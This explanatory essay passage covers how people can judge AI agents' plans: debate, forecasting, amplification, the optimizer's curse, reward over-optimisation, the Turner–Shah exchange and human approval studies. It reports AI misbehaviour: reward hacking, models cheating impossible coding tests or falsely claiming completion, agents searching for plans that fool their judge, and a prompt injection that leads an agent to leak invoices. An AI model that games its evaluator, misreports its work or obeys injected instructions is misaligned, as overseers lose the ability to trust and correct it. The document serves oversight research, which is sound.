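The single adviser changed many minds in both directions and left people much more confident but no more accurate. Debate corrected about as many people and misled far fewer, and its gain in accuracy was statistically significant. The evidence for debate over a single adviser is weaker than the table suggests because the debate group started with lower accuracy, and with groups of this size chance could account for the difference in final accuracy. Participants who began with a false general belief raised their accuracy from 20.0% to 44.4% but were still wrong more often than right.

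Combining independent judgments helped further. When the researchers grouped participants who had read the same debate into threes and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion afterwards did not help. Accuracy in the groups that talked went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. A company with three judges might therefore do better to count their votes before they discuss the case.

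Another form of debate did worse in a test by Jain and colleagues. Participants saw one argument for each side and no replies, and their accuracy did not improve. The arguments neither helped them when the AI's verdict was right nor hurt them when it was wrong, possibly because they ignored the arguments. Carro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with language models, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

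Debate can also supply the training signal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model solved mathematics problems, a critic argued against its solutions, and a weaker model judged. Without the critic, the solver quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors. With the critic, the judge remained useful throughout training and the solver became more accurate. But the researchers had to restrain the critic, which might otherwise have learned to fool the judge too. All the judging was automatic, and every problem had a checkable answer.

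A debate about Plan B would have no such answer until the move was over. The two debaters would also have the same gaps in their knowledge. If they are copies of one model that has never encountered an exposure of this kind, they can argue for ten rounds without mentioning the exposure.

### Asking forecasters

A judge who has a full list of outcomes may still not know how likely each one is. She can turn each outcome into a question with a definite answer, such as "Will anyone outside the company be able to open the customer records within 30 days of the move?" Several forecasters independently estimate the probability of a yes, and she averages their estimates and combines the result with the company's utilities.

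Forecasters need a reason to report what they believe. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, penalises a forecast *p* by (*p* − 1)² if the event happens and by *p*² if it doesn't. If the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so honest forecasts score best. With rare events, however, the advantage is very small. Suppose the records are exposed in 3% of runs. A forecaster who says 0% does worse than one who says 3% by an average of 0.03², or 0.0009 points per question. Their records will look almost the same, although the difference between 0% and 3% changes which plan ranks first.

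The company also never learns whether a forecast about a rejected plan was right. As with forecasts inside MONA, the question has to be about the exposure itself, not whether the company will record a success.

There is little evidence that forecasters help people judge plans. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and others in which language models' predictions of future events became 17% to 28% more accurate when given the median human forecast. That supports combining people's forecasts with those of models. The best result on a task close to judging plans still comes from Wen and colleagues, whose trained model was better than experts at predicting which research method would perform better.

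### Stronger judges for stronger agents

As agents improve, the models that help their judges have to improve too, and somebody has to make sure that the helpers themselves are reliable. Christiano's answer, in Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?*, is to strengthen the judge and the agent in turns:

1. A person trains a weak agent whose actions she can evaluate alone.
2. With that agent's help, she evaluates and trains a slightly stronger one.
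3. The stronger agent then helps her evaluate the next, and so on.

The person never has to judge a far more capable agent alone. Christiano called this process central to his optimism about approval-directed agents, and he said it depends on the person and her helper together being smart enough to evaluate the new agent's actions.

That depends on how much the help adds at each step. Suppose we score each agent by its ability, and each judge by the ability of the strongest agent she can evaluate. A judge reaches 8 alone, and a helper adds half its own ability. With a helper at 8 she reaches 12, with one at 12 she reaches 14, and the next two steps bring her to 15 and 15.5. She approaches 16 but never passes it. If each helper instead let her evaluate agents 10% stronger than itself, the process could continue indefinitely. The argument therefore holds only if the judge and helper together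 can evaluate agents stronger than the helper, by a margin that doesn't shrink toward zero.

Some experiments have found such a margin. Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict when it was confident and otherwise used a majority vote of people with search results and quotations. This combination was right on 91.3% of sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. On the broader set of questions that Xu and colleagues used, the best combination reached 69.3% and the AI alone 68.9%, a difference too small for their study to detect reliably. Neither team went on to evaluate a stronger agent, so these results don't test the step that Christiano's argument relies on.

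The helper also has to be honest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests of recent models on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished. A model that cheats or makes false claims about its own work may not be a dependable critic of its successor's work.

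Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a similar chain, in which each generation of agents helps to establish whether the next is safe. Their main objection is that errors can pass unnoticed from one generation to the next, even if no agent intends sabotage. If each step has a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw that the judge misses, and nobody finds such flaws later, the chance that the chain contains at least one is 33% after 20 steps and 64% after 50.

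Christiano's reply is that later steps can repair earlier ones. When he first proposed approval-directed agents, he argued that they could correct flaws in their own design and would search for flaws if people wanted them to. He also expected small changes to be more predictable than large ones. Let *x* be the chance that the current team of judge and helper has a serious flaw, *e* the chance that a step introduces one into a sound team, and *c* the chance that a step removes an existing one. Then

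$$x_{n+1} = (1-c)\,x_n + e\,(1-x_n)$$

and *x* levels off at *e* ÷ (*e* + *c*). With *e* at 2% and *c* at 20%, it never rises above about 9%. With *c* at only 1%, it approaches 67%. The reply works if people and their helpers find old flaws much faster than they add new ones.

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect the opposite for the flaws that matter most. Training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so the ones that remain are those they are least likely to catch. Agents that share data and training methods also tend to make the same errors, so extra checks add less than they appear to. If five independent checks each miss a flaw 20% of the time, all five will miss it about 0.03% of the time. But if none of the five can detect a particular 5% of flaws, at least 5% will get through.

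They note that in most fields, later work or the finished system's behaviour reveals missed errors. They doubt that this can protect people from a misaligned AI, which might do catastrophic damage before anyone notices the mistake. A company that moves databases is better placed, because an outside auditor can find open records after one move, and the designers can correct the judge, the helper and the rubric before they train the next agent.

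## How choosing the top-rated plan magnifies errors

Even with good help, a judge will rate some plans too high and others too low. If her errors have no consistent direction, they average out over all the plans she sees. But the plan the company chooses will tend to be overrated, because overrating a plan makes it more likely to rank first.

Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, retold in the encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the average rises to about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

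The disappointment shrinks when one option really is better than the others, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction changed their figure for the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options whose true values are one point apart.

### The best of ten and the best of a hundred

Suppose the agent can write as many plans for the database move as the company wants. Their true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's rating *U* is the true value *V* plus an independent error *X*, which also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average true value of plans with a given rating is then

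$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)} \times U = \frac{U}{2}$$

A high rating can come from a good plan or a lucky error, and here the two contribute equally.

| Plans considered | Average rating of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Considering more plans still helps, because the true value of the top-rated plan keeps rising. But the gap between its rating and its true value rises just as fast. That gap matters when the company compares the plan with something outside the ranking. If any move takes staff time worth 2 points, the top-rated of ten plans looks worth carrying out because its rating is 2.2, but on average it loses 0.9 points.

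### Errors with heavy tails

If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, only about one plan in 3.5 million has an error above 5. But a judge who misunderstands a plan can be wrong by much more than 5, for example by counting a saving that would never happen or by missing that the plan deletes the only backup.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if values become rarer only slowly as they get more extreme. Suppose the judge's errors are as before for 99% of plans, but she badly overrates the other 1%, whatever their true value. Half of these get between 10 and 20 points too many, a quarter get between 20 and 40, an eighth get between 40 and 80, and so on.

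| Plans considered | Winner's true value, ordinary errors only | Winner's true value, 1% badly overrated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 1.44 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.02 |

With 1,000 plans, about ten are badly overrated. The top-rated plan is almost always the one with the largest error. Its rating is typically above 100, but on average it is no better than a plan picked at random.

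When rating errors follow a bell curve, a huge error is far less likely than a moderate error combined with a moderately good plan. A plan rated 10 therefore most likely has a true value of about 5 and an error of about 5. With heavy-tailed errors, however, a plan rated 100 most likely has an error of about 100.

The usual way to test a judge is to show her random pairs of plans and count how often she prefers the better one. She would be right 75% of the time with ordinary errors alone and 74.5% with the overrated plans included. Designers would need around 30,000 pairs to detect the difference. Labels that look equally accurate on this test can therefore lead to very different results when an agent searches a thousand plans for the highest rating.

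*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for errors that are independent of true value. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than true value, the average true value of plans rated above a threshold falls back to that of an unselected plan as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, that average rises without limit.

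The name refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error's distribution determines which form applies. The fall from 1.07 to 0.02 in the table is an example of the strong form.

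Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On random sequences of word fragments, the smaller model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors, while the larger model's were ambiguous. On text written by a chatbot, the larger model's rewards also looked roughly normal. The researchers then searched for text that the larger model would give extreme rewards, but found only modest rewards. Both models are now old, and neither was scoring plans, so these tests are weak evidence about how people misjudge plans.

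Light tails are also not enough if the size of the error depends on the plan's quality, as Kwa and colleagues expect it to in practice. Suppose a judge rates excellent and terrible plans exactly, but her ratings of plans worth between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The top-rated plan will then usually be an overrated mediocre one, and its average value will stay below 1 however many plans the company considers.

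The result can be even worse if bad plans attract the largest errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes such a case, where optimising the measure drives the true value towards zero, its lowest possible level. A database plan that skips the final checks might be an example, because skipping them makes the plan more dangerous but also makes it look quicker and simpler.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

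A reward model adds its own errors to those of the judges it learned from. Over-optimisation means pushing the model's score so high that true quality suffers.

The standard study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n*, which means generating *n* replies and taking the one with the highest score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

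To measure how hard they had optimised, they used the KL divergence, which indicates how far the new choices have moved from those of the original policy. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.4 for ten replies and 5.9 for a thousand. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

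where α and β depend on the reward model. The researchers fitted the first formula to results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. It implies that the whole gain is lost at four times the divergence at which the gain peaks. If quality peaked at the best of 30 replies, for example, the gain would be gone at about the best of 46,000.

Larger reward models and more labels delayed the fall, though models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues also noted that independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because the true score would then always rise with the rating, as in the first table. The errors must have been closer to those in the second table, or have depended on the replies.

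Over-optimisation can also happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve for methods such as DPO, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences.

More recent work asks how hard designers can optimise with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

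$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that designers allow. They proved the law for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, and then tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It fitted very well, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation.

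Searching harder without more comparisons therefore soon stops helping and can do harm. More comparisons raise the limit, but slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm of their number, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

These experiments treat the gold model's score as the truth, so they measure only how far the reward model departs from its judge. They leave out any errors that the judges share, which collecting more comparisons can't remove.

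Best-of-*n* remains vulnerable in 2026. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for language models. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds the problem in robots that generate several possible actions and carry out the highest-scoring one, which is closer to choosing a plan. *Whether or Where?* (2026) looks for an early warning in how well a reward model's highest scores match actual results, because a model can be accurate on average replies and still be wrong about the ones it scores highest. It also cites tests in which reasoning with corrupted steps kept a high reward as long as it was fluent.

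### Turner's argument

So far, overrated plans have come first by chance. An agent could also look for them deliberately. In 2022 Alex Turner argued that designers invite this when they build an agent whose goal is to find plans that a judge will rate highly. His argument runs as follows:

1. Such an agent cares about the judge's evaluations. If the designers wanted safe customer records, it cares about plans that the judge believes will keep the records safe.
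2. From the agent's point of view, a plan that fools the judge is as good as one that deserves its rating, and better if it gets a higher one.
3. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Among so many, some will fool any judge we could realistically build, or even persuade her to give an absurdly high score.
4. A capable agent will find these plans because it is looking for the highest rating. Its designers therefore need a judge that no plan within the agent's reach can fool.
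5. An agent that wants the records to be safe has no reason to look for such plans. It might fool itself by accident, but it would see a plan to mislead its own judgment as a threat to the records.
6. Designers could therefore train an agent to have the goal itself, and the training signals would not have to be exact.

Turner compares a child who wants to work hard with one who wants to do whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard. If the second child is clever, he will study his mother's weaknesses.

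The last step relies on the idea that an imperfect goal can still work. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner describes two students, one slightly more interested in grades and the other in learning. They make different daily choices, but both do well at school. He thinks of values as many small influences on an agent's decisions, which steer its search for plans but are not what it maximises.

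He doesn't object to every use of ratings. Designers can reward an agent during training without making it care about rewards, and a person who compares three plans and picks the best isn't searching for ways to fool herself. He objects to Christiano's approval-directed agents if they have as many possible actions as there are three-paragraph descriptions in English, which are about as long as a plan. He expects the problem to be mild if the agent has only a few simple actions to choose from.

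Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a judge that is secure against an agent of equal ability, and about 90% confident even if the judge were somewhat smarter than the agent.

### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah agreed that an agent might search for errors in its judge, but disagreed that designers should therefore abandon such agents. Every proposal uses some information about what is good to select the agent's plans. If this process goes slightly wrong, strong selection favours plans that fit a slightly wrong target, whether the error is in the judge's ratings or in the goal the agent learned.

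Suppose the second child turns out almost right and values challenging work for its own sake. He enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades, but he never tries to fool his mother.

Shah also argued that designers can't instil the right goal without good evaluations. In one of his examples, designers train an agent to make diamonds, and it puts a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. If they reward this by mistake, they are training an agent whose goal is to produce pictures of diamonds. Similarly, a company that keeps rewarding database moves with undetected exposures may end up with an agent whose goal is to pass the usual checks.

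He also doesn't think that considering only a few plans makes an agent safe, since a trained agent's first three ideas are already the result of strong selection.

Finally, Shah questioned how good the judge would have to be, arguing that the judge only needs to withstand this particular agent. With access to the agent's reasoning and training history, she could judge its reasons as well as the finished plan. She could also refuse to let the agent become more capable until her own abilities had caught up.

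### What they concede and how to test it

Turner and Shah agree on a good deal. Turner grants that instilling a goal is hard, that an agent with a bad goal could be deadly, and that even an agent with a good one can be fooled. When another researcher pointed to people who reason their way into cults and crazy ideologies, Turner accepted this as evidence that dangerous ideas are more common than he had thought. Shah grants that an agent with the right goal would avoid the problem, that a judge who sees only the finished plan is easy to trick, and that a perfect judge is unrealistic. He also expects most AI systems in the near to medium term to have direct goals, but he argues that it isn't obvious which approach is better.

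They mainly disagree about how accurate evaluations have to be for each approach. Shah himself raised the possibility that an 80% solution is enough to instil a goal, whereas an agent that optimises evaluations needs a solution that is more than 99% right. Turner's approach would then have a large practical advantage, though it would have little if both approaches need about the same accuracy.

Shah suggested two kinds of evidence that could change his mind. One is a method that instils the intended goal even though its evaluations are poor. The other is a plausible failure that would affect agents that optimise evaluations, with no similar failure for agents that have their own goals.

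To test whether an agent's goal is high ratings or safe records, designers could train several agents on database moves, each with a different known share of wrong labels. They would then give every agent a new judge with a different blind spot, describe that blind spot to the agent, and allow it much more time to plan. An agent whose goal is high ratings should start to exploit the blind spot, while one whose goal is safe records should not. Comparing the agents could show how large the share of wrong labels can be before training produces the wrong goal.

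In the over-optimisation studies, quality fell during reinforcement learning as well as when the researchers selected among finished replies, so errors in the evaluations can damage the policy itself. This supports Shah's view that training signals can't be arbitrarily inexact. But it doesn't show whether the trained models were pursuing high scores or had merely picked up habits that the reward model overrated.

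### Fewer candidates, or a random choice among the best

The simplest remedy is to consider fewer plans. Another is to consider many but pick at random from the best-rated ones. The table shows how each remedy affects the two kinds of error described earlier.

| How the company chooses | True value, ordinary errors only | True value, 1% badly overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated of 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.02 |
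| Top-rated of 20 | 1.32 | 1.08 |
| Random choice from the best-rated 100 of 1,000 | 1.24 | 1.15 |

Both remedies give up almost half the benefit of a wide search if the judge's errors are ordinary, but prevent most of the damage if they are not. The company has to decide without knowing which kind of errors the judge makes. A random choice from the 100 top-rated plans also has about a 10% chance of picking a badly overrated one. That may be tolerable in training, but not when such a plan might expose customer records.

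In soft best-of-*n*, the chance of picking a plan depends on its score, and a setting β controls how strongly. At β = 0 every plan is equally likely, and at very high β the top-scoring plan is always chosen. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested this on robot actions, with 75 candidates in 60 test cases. Moderate settings did better than always taking the top score, but no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error, so the paper calls the benefit modest.

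Basing the lottery on scores also works poorly when errors are heavy-tailed, because a plan rated 100 will get nearly all the probability unless β is close to zero. A lottery based on rank, like the one in the table, avoids this.

In training, designers can limit how far the policy moves from the original, which resembles considering fewer candidates. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing KL divergence from the original policy had about the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. Kwa and colleagues proved that such a limit can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. For example, if an agent proposes a plan rated 10,000 in one of every thousand tasks, its average rating rises by 10, although its behaviour has hardly changed.

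### Shrinking and penalising uncertain scores

Smith and Winkler recommended adjusting each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and adjusting the least reliable estimates most. If the plans for a task have an average value of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, and the error in a rating has a standard deviation of *e*, the adjusted rating is

$$m + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}\,(\text{rating} - m)$$

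When all ratings are equally reliable, this doesn't change the order of the plans. It only gives the company a realistic estimate of the winner's value, which it needs to decide whether to go ahead. The order can change when some ratings are less reliable than others. Suppose a judge rates the familiar Plan A at 9.4, with a typical error of 1, and the inventive Plan B at 11.72, with a typical error of 4. Let *s* be 3.

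| Plan | Rating | Adjusted, if the average plan is worth 5 | Adjusted, if the average plan is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.4 | 8.96 | 9.46 |
| B | 11.72 | 7.42 | 10.62 |

The choice now depends on how good database plans usually are, which the company may not know. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that such adjustments are especially sensitive to prior assumptions when people report only selected results, and proposes a less sensitive method. Mudd (2026) reports that this method reduced bias more than existing methods in evaluations at Meta, but Meta has a steady supply of comparable past results, which a company that moves its database once a decade lacks.

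The formula also assumes normal errors. In the heavy-tailed example, it would cut a rating of 100 roughly in half, and the plan would still come first. A company that knew about the 1% of overrated plans could discard every rating above 7 and recover nearly all the benefit of a wide search. This works only because the ratings of the good and the overrated plans don't overlap in that example. Turner's follow-up essay includes a more general objection, that a wide enough search will also find the flaws in the prior assumptions.

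Another approach is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's score. Designers can train several reward models and penalise plans that the models score differently, or they can penalise plans unlike those in the training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* uses the second method, and its results kept improving as the number of candidates grew, while those of ordinary best-of-*n* got worse.

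But designers must choose how much weight to give the penalty. If they subtract the full typical error, Plan A wins by 8.4 to 7.72, and if they subtract half of it, Plan B wins by 9.72 to 8.9. The penalty also lowers the scores of good new ideas, as it would have for Move 37. And if every reward model learned from judges who overlooked the exposed records, the models' scores will agree and the plan will get no penalty.

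In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) propose a simple variant of best-of-*n* that provably eliminates reward hacking. Their guarantee concerns the win rate, which is how often the chosen reply beats another. This suits chatbots, but win rate doesn't measure how much better or worse the chosen option is. A plan that is slightly better 98% of the time and loses the customer records 2% of the time would still have a high win rate.

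### Relabelling the winners

A company can also have a second judge rate the top-rated plans. The second rating wasn't used to choose those plans, so luck hasn't inflated it. In the example with ordinary errors, the top-rated of 100 plans has an average rating of 3.5, but a second judge would give it 1.8 on average, which is its average true value.

Second labels can also improve the choice. If a second judge rated all 100 plans and the company averaged the two ratings, the winner's true value would rise from 1.77 to about 2.05. If she rated only the first judge's top ten, the company would get nearly all of that gain with a tenth of the work. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends spending most effort on the options that look best and trying to prove them wrong.

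When errors are heavy-tailed, the company should rank the finalists by the new labels alone rather than average them with the old ones. If the first judge gave a plan 100 and the second gives it 0, the average of 50 still puts it first.

Using a second judge costs more than the other remedies because it takes a skilled person's time, and it works only if the second judge makes different errors from the first. It also works only once for each set of plans. If the agent can revise a rejected plan and resubmit it until the second judge approves, the company is again selecting for errors, this time the second judge's.

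## Approving or rejecting a plan before the agent acts

A correct ranking doesn't show whether the company should run the best plan. If the agent's three plans for the database move are worth −3, −8 and −20 compared with leaving the database alone, the company should reject all three, but the ranking would be the same if the best plan were worth +3.

### How much risk to accept

Take a plan that gains *G* if it goes well and costs *L* if it goes badly, both measured against not running it. If *p* is the chance of harm, the plan is worth running when

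$$(1-p)\,G - p\,L > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

For Plan B, with a gain of 14 and a loss of 100, the threshold is about 12%, so a 2% chance of data loss is acceptable. But suppose the company values its records more highly, with a gain of 10 for success and a loss of 1,000 if the records are lost. The threshold is then 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1%. A plan with a 0.5% chance of harm is worth 4.95, and one with a 2% chance is worth −10.2.

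The judge therefore has to distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, although an agent might describe both as "very low risk". Her own experience will rarely be enough to tell them apart.

The threshold also depends on the alternatives. If the old server is failing and leaving the database there would lose the company 3 points on average, the company can accept a risk of up to 1.3%. If the agent could instead write a safe plan worth 6 points, the threshold for the risky plan falls to 0.4%.

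### Making a rough estimate good enough

Designers can raise the threshold by making failures less costly. The table starts from a gain of 10 and a loss of 1,000.

| Safeguard | Average loss if the plan goes wrong | Highest acceptable chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| The agent can reach only the less sensitive records | 200 | 4.8% |
| The agent moves 1% of the records first, and a check stops nine out of ten faulty moves | 109 | 8.4% |
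| The old database stays intact, so the company can switch back | 40 | 20% |

With the last safeguard, the judge only has to tell whether the risk is above or below one in five. Safeguards take time and money, so they lower the gain, but usually by much less than they lower the loss.

Smaller steps help only if someone checks each result before the agent takes the next step. If the agent moves the records in a hundred batches without stopping, each batch has a hundredth of the gain and a hundredth of the loss, so the threshold stays at 1%. Switching back restores lost records, but it can't retrieve records that strangers have already copied.

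Software practitioners already seem to judge requests partly in this way. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82.2% were more willing to approve an action in an isolated environment, and 81.3% were more willing when the agent's access had clear limits. If the action involved deleting files, 69.2% were less willing to approve it.

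### What a plan should state

A judge can't apply the threshold if the plan leaves out what might go wrong. For the database move, the agent could submit a form like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| The company's instructions, word for word | Move the customer records. Nobody outside the company may read them. |
| Actions | Copy the records, convert them, connect the new server (exact commands attached) |
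| Resources | Reads the old server and writes to the new one |
| Expected result | The same number of records on both servers by 6 a.m. |
| What counts as failure | A missing record, or one that an outsider can open |
| How to undo it | Switch back to the old server, which stays unchanged for 30 days |
| Safe places to stop | After the copy and after the conversion |

Many approval requests give the user little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that in 31 of them the user had approved a request that didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products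 show a single command on one line, while requests to approve a whole plan are among the most informative.

Listing the actions may still not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Malicious instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks harmless unless the user knows how the agent made the report.

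They recommend quoting the user's original restriction, showing the exact action, stating its combined effect with earlier steps, and linking each claim to evidence. For the database, the combined effect might be "After step 3, the new server will be online without access rules." The facts should come from the company's own systems where possible, since the agent may have misunderstood or misdescribed what it is about to do. If nobody knows whether the access rules will carry over, the form should list that as unknown.

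### Questions and departures

A judge should send a plan back with a question if the answer could change her decision and is worth the delay. Suppose she thinks the chance of harm is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%, depending on whether the copy includes the access rules. The average is 1.25%, so without further information she should reject the plan. If she asks and gets a reliable answer, she can approve the plan when the chance is 0.5%, which is worth 4.95 points, and reject it when the chance is 2%. Since the two cases are equally likely, asking is worth about 2.5 points, minus the value lost to the delay.

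When a judge rejects a plan, she should say how much of it she is rejecting. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting an entire approach. "Don't delete the old database" leaves the agent free to continue moving the records, while "Don't move the records over the internet" requires a new plan. She should also limit how often the agent can resubmit, because repeated attempts select for plans whose flaws she misses.

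Her approval covers only the plan she read. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking again if the details of an action change after the review. Designers could let the agent retry a failed copy on its own but require it to ask before it uses a resource that isn't on the form, takes a step it can't undo, or continues after an unexpected result. Stopping can also do harm if it leaves half the records on each server, so the form lists safe places to stop.

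Developers often step in for similar reasons. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 51% said they intervened when an agent changed more than they had asked. Of those who intervened for this reason, 59% wanted the agent to check with them when it departed from its plan, compared with 34% of the others.

### Do people notice flawed plans?

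*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment with 248 people recruited online. An agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote plans for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking a flight and setting an alarm. Three plans were correct and three were flawed. One group could edit the plans before the agent carried them out, another could correct the agent's actions along the way, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

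In the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, participants trusted both flawed and correct plans 87% of the time on average. Their answers therefore gave almost no information about which plans were flawed.

The currency plan is the clearest case. It put two transactions into one step, although participants had learned in a tutorial that the agent could carry out only one action per step. In these groups, 80% to 89% of participants trusted the plan, but the agent never completed the task correctly. The evidence from the credit card plan is weaker because the agent completed that task correctly in more than 70% of cases despite the plan's flaw.

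Letting people edit the plans had mixed effects. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. On the currency task, editing raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also made good plans worse. On the alarm task, where the original plan was correct, the agent succeeded in 89% to 95% of cases without editing and in 75% to 82% with it.

A correct plan did not guarantee a correct result either. For a trip to Japan, the agent had a good plan but usually chose the wrong itinerary when it carried out the plan. It succeeded in 3% to 6% of cases when it worked alone and in 22% to 23% when people could correct its actions.

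The tasks were simulated, and the bonus for a good plan was only five pence, so people might read more carefully when their own money or records are at stake. Current agents also make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo, but the remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier to spot.

### Hits and false alarms

A judge could catch every harmful plan by rejecting everything, so designers have to count the good plans she rejects (false alarms) as well as the harmful ones (hits).

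Hossain and colleagues measured both with 80 volunteers, who each reviewed 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests would have broken the user's rules. Twenty volunteers used each of four displays. The table's last column applies their rates to 1,000 plans, ten of them harmful, again with a gain of 10 for a good plan and a loss of 1,000 for a harmful one.

| What the judge saw | Hits | False alarms | Total value of 1,000 plans |
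|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 3,600 |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 4,600 |
| The same, plus the user's rules and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 5,400 |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 6,100 |

Approving all 1,000 plans would lose 100 points, so even the least effective display is useful here. With the last display, judges catch about three more harmful plans than with the least effective one, but they also reject about 58 more good ones. That trade is worthwhile if a disaster loses more than about 19 times as many points as a success gains.

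If a disaster cost only 100, the company would do better to approve every plan than to use any of these judges. The 1% chance of harm would be far below the 9% threshold, and the false alarms would cost more than the hits would save.

Chance could explain the last display's advantage over the log. The volunteers also judged single requests, half of them harmful, and a judge who sees one harmful plan in a hundred may be less alert.

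### When approval becomes a habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to take individual actions. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate isn't necessarily a problem. Anthropic therefore also tested whether people would stop a harmful one.

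Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They rejected about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most human approvals with an automatic check.

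Other research also suggests that many people approve requests without reading them closely:

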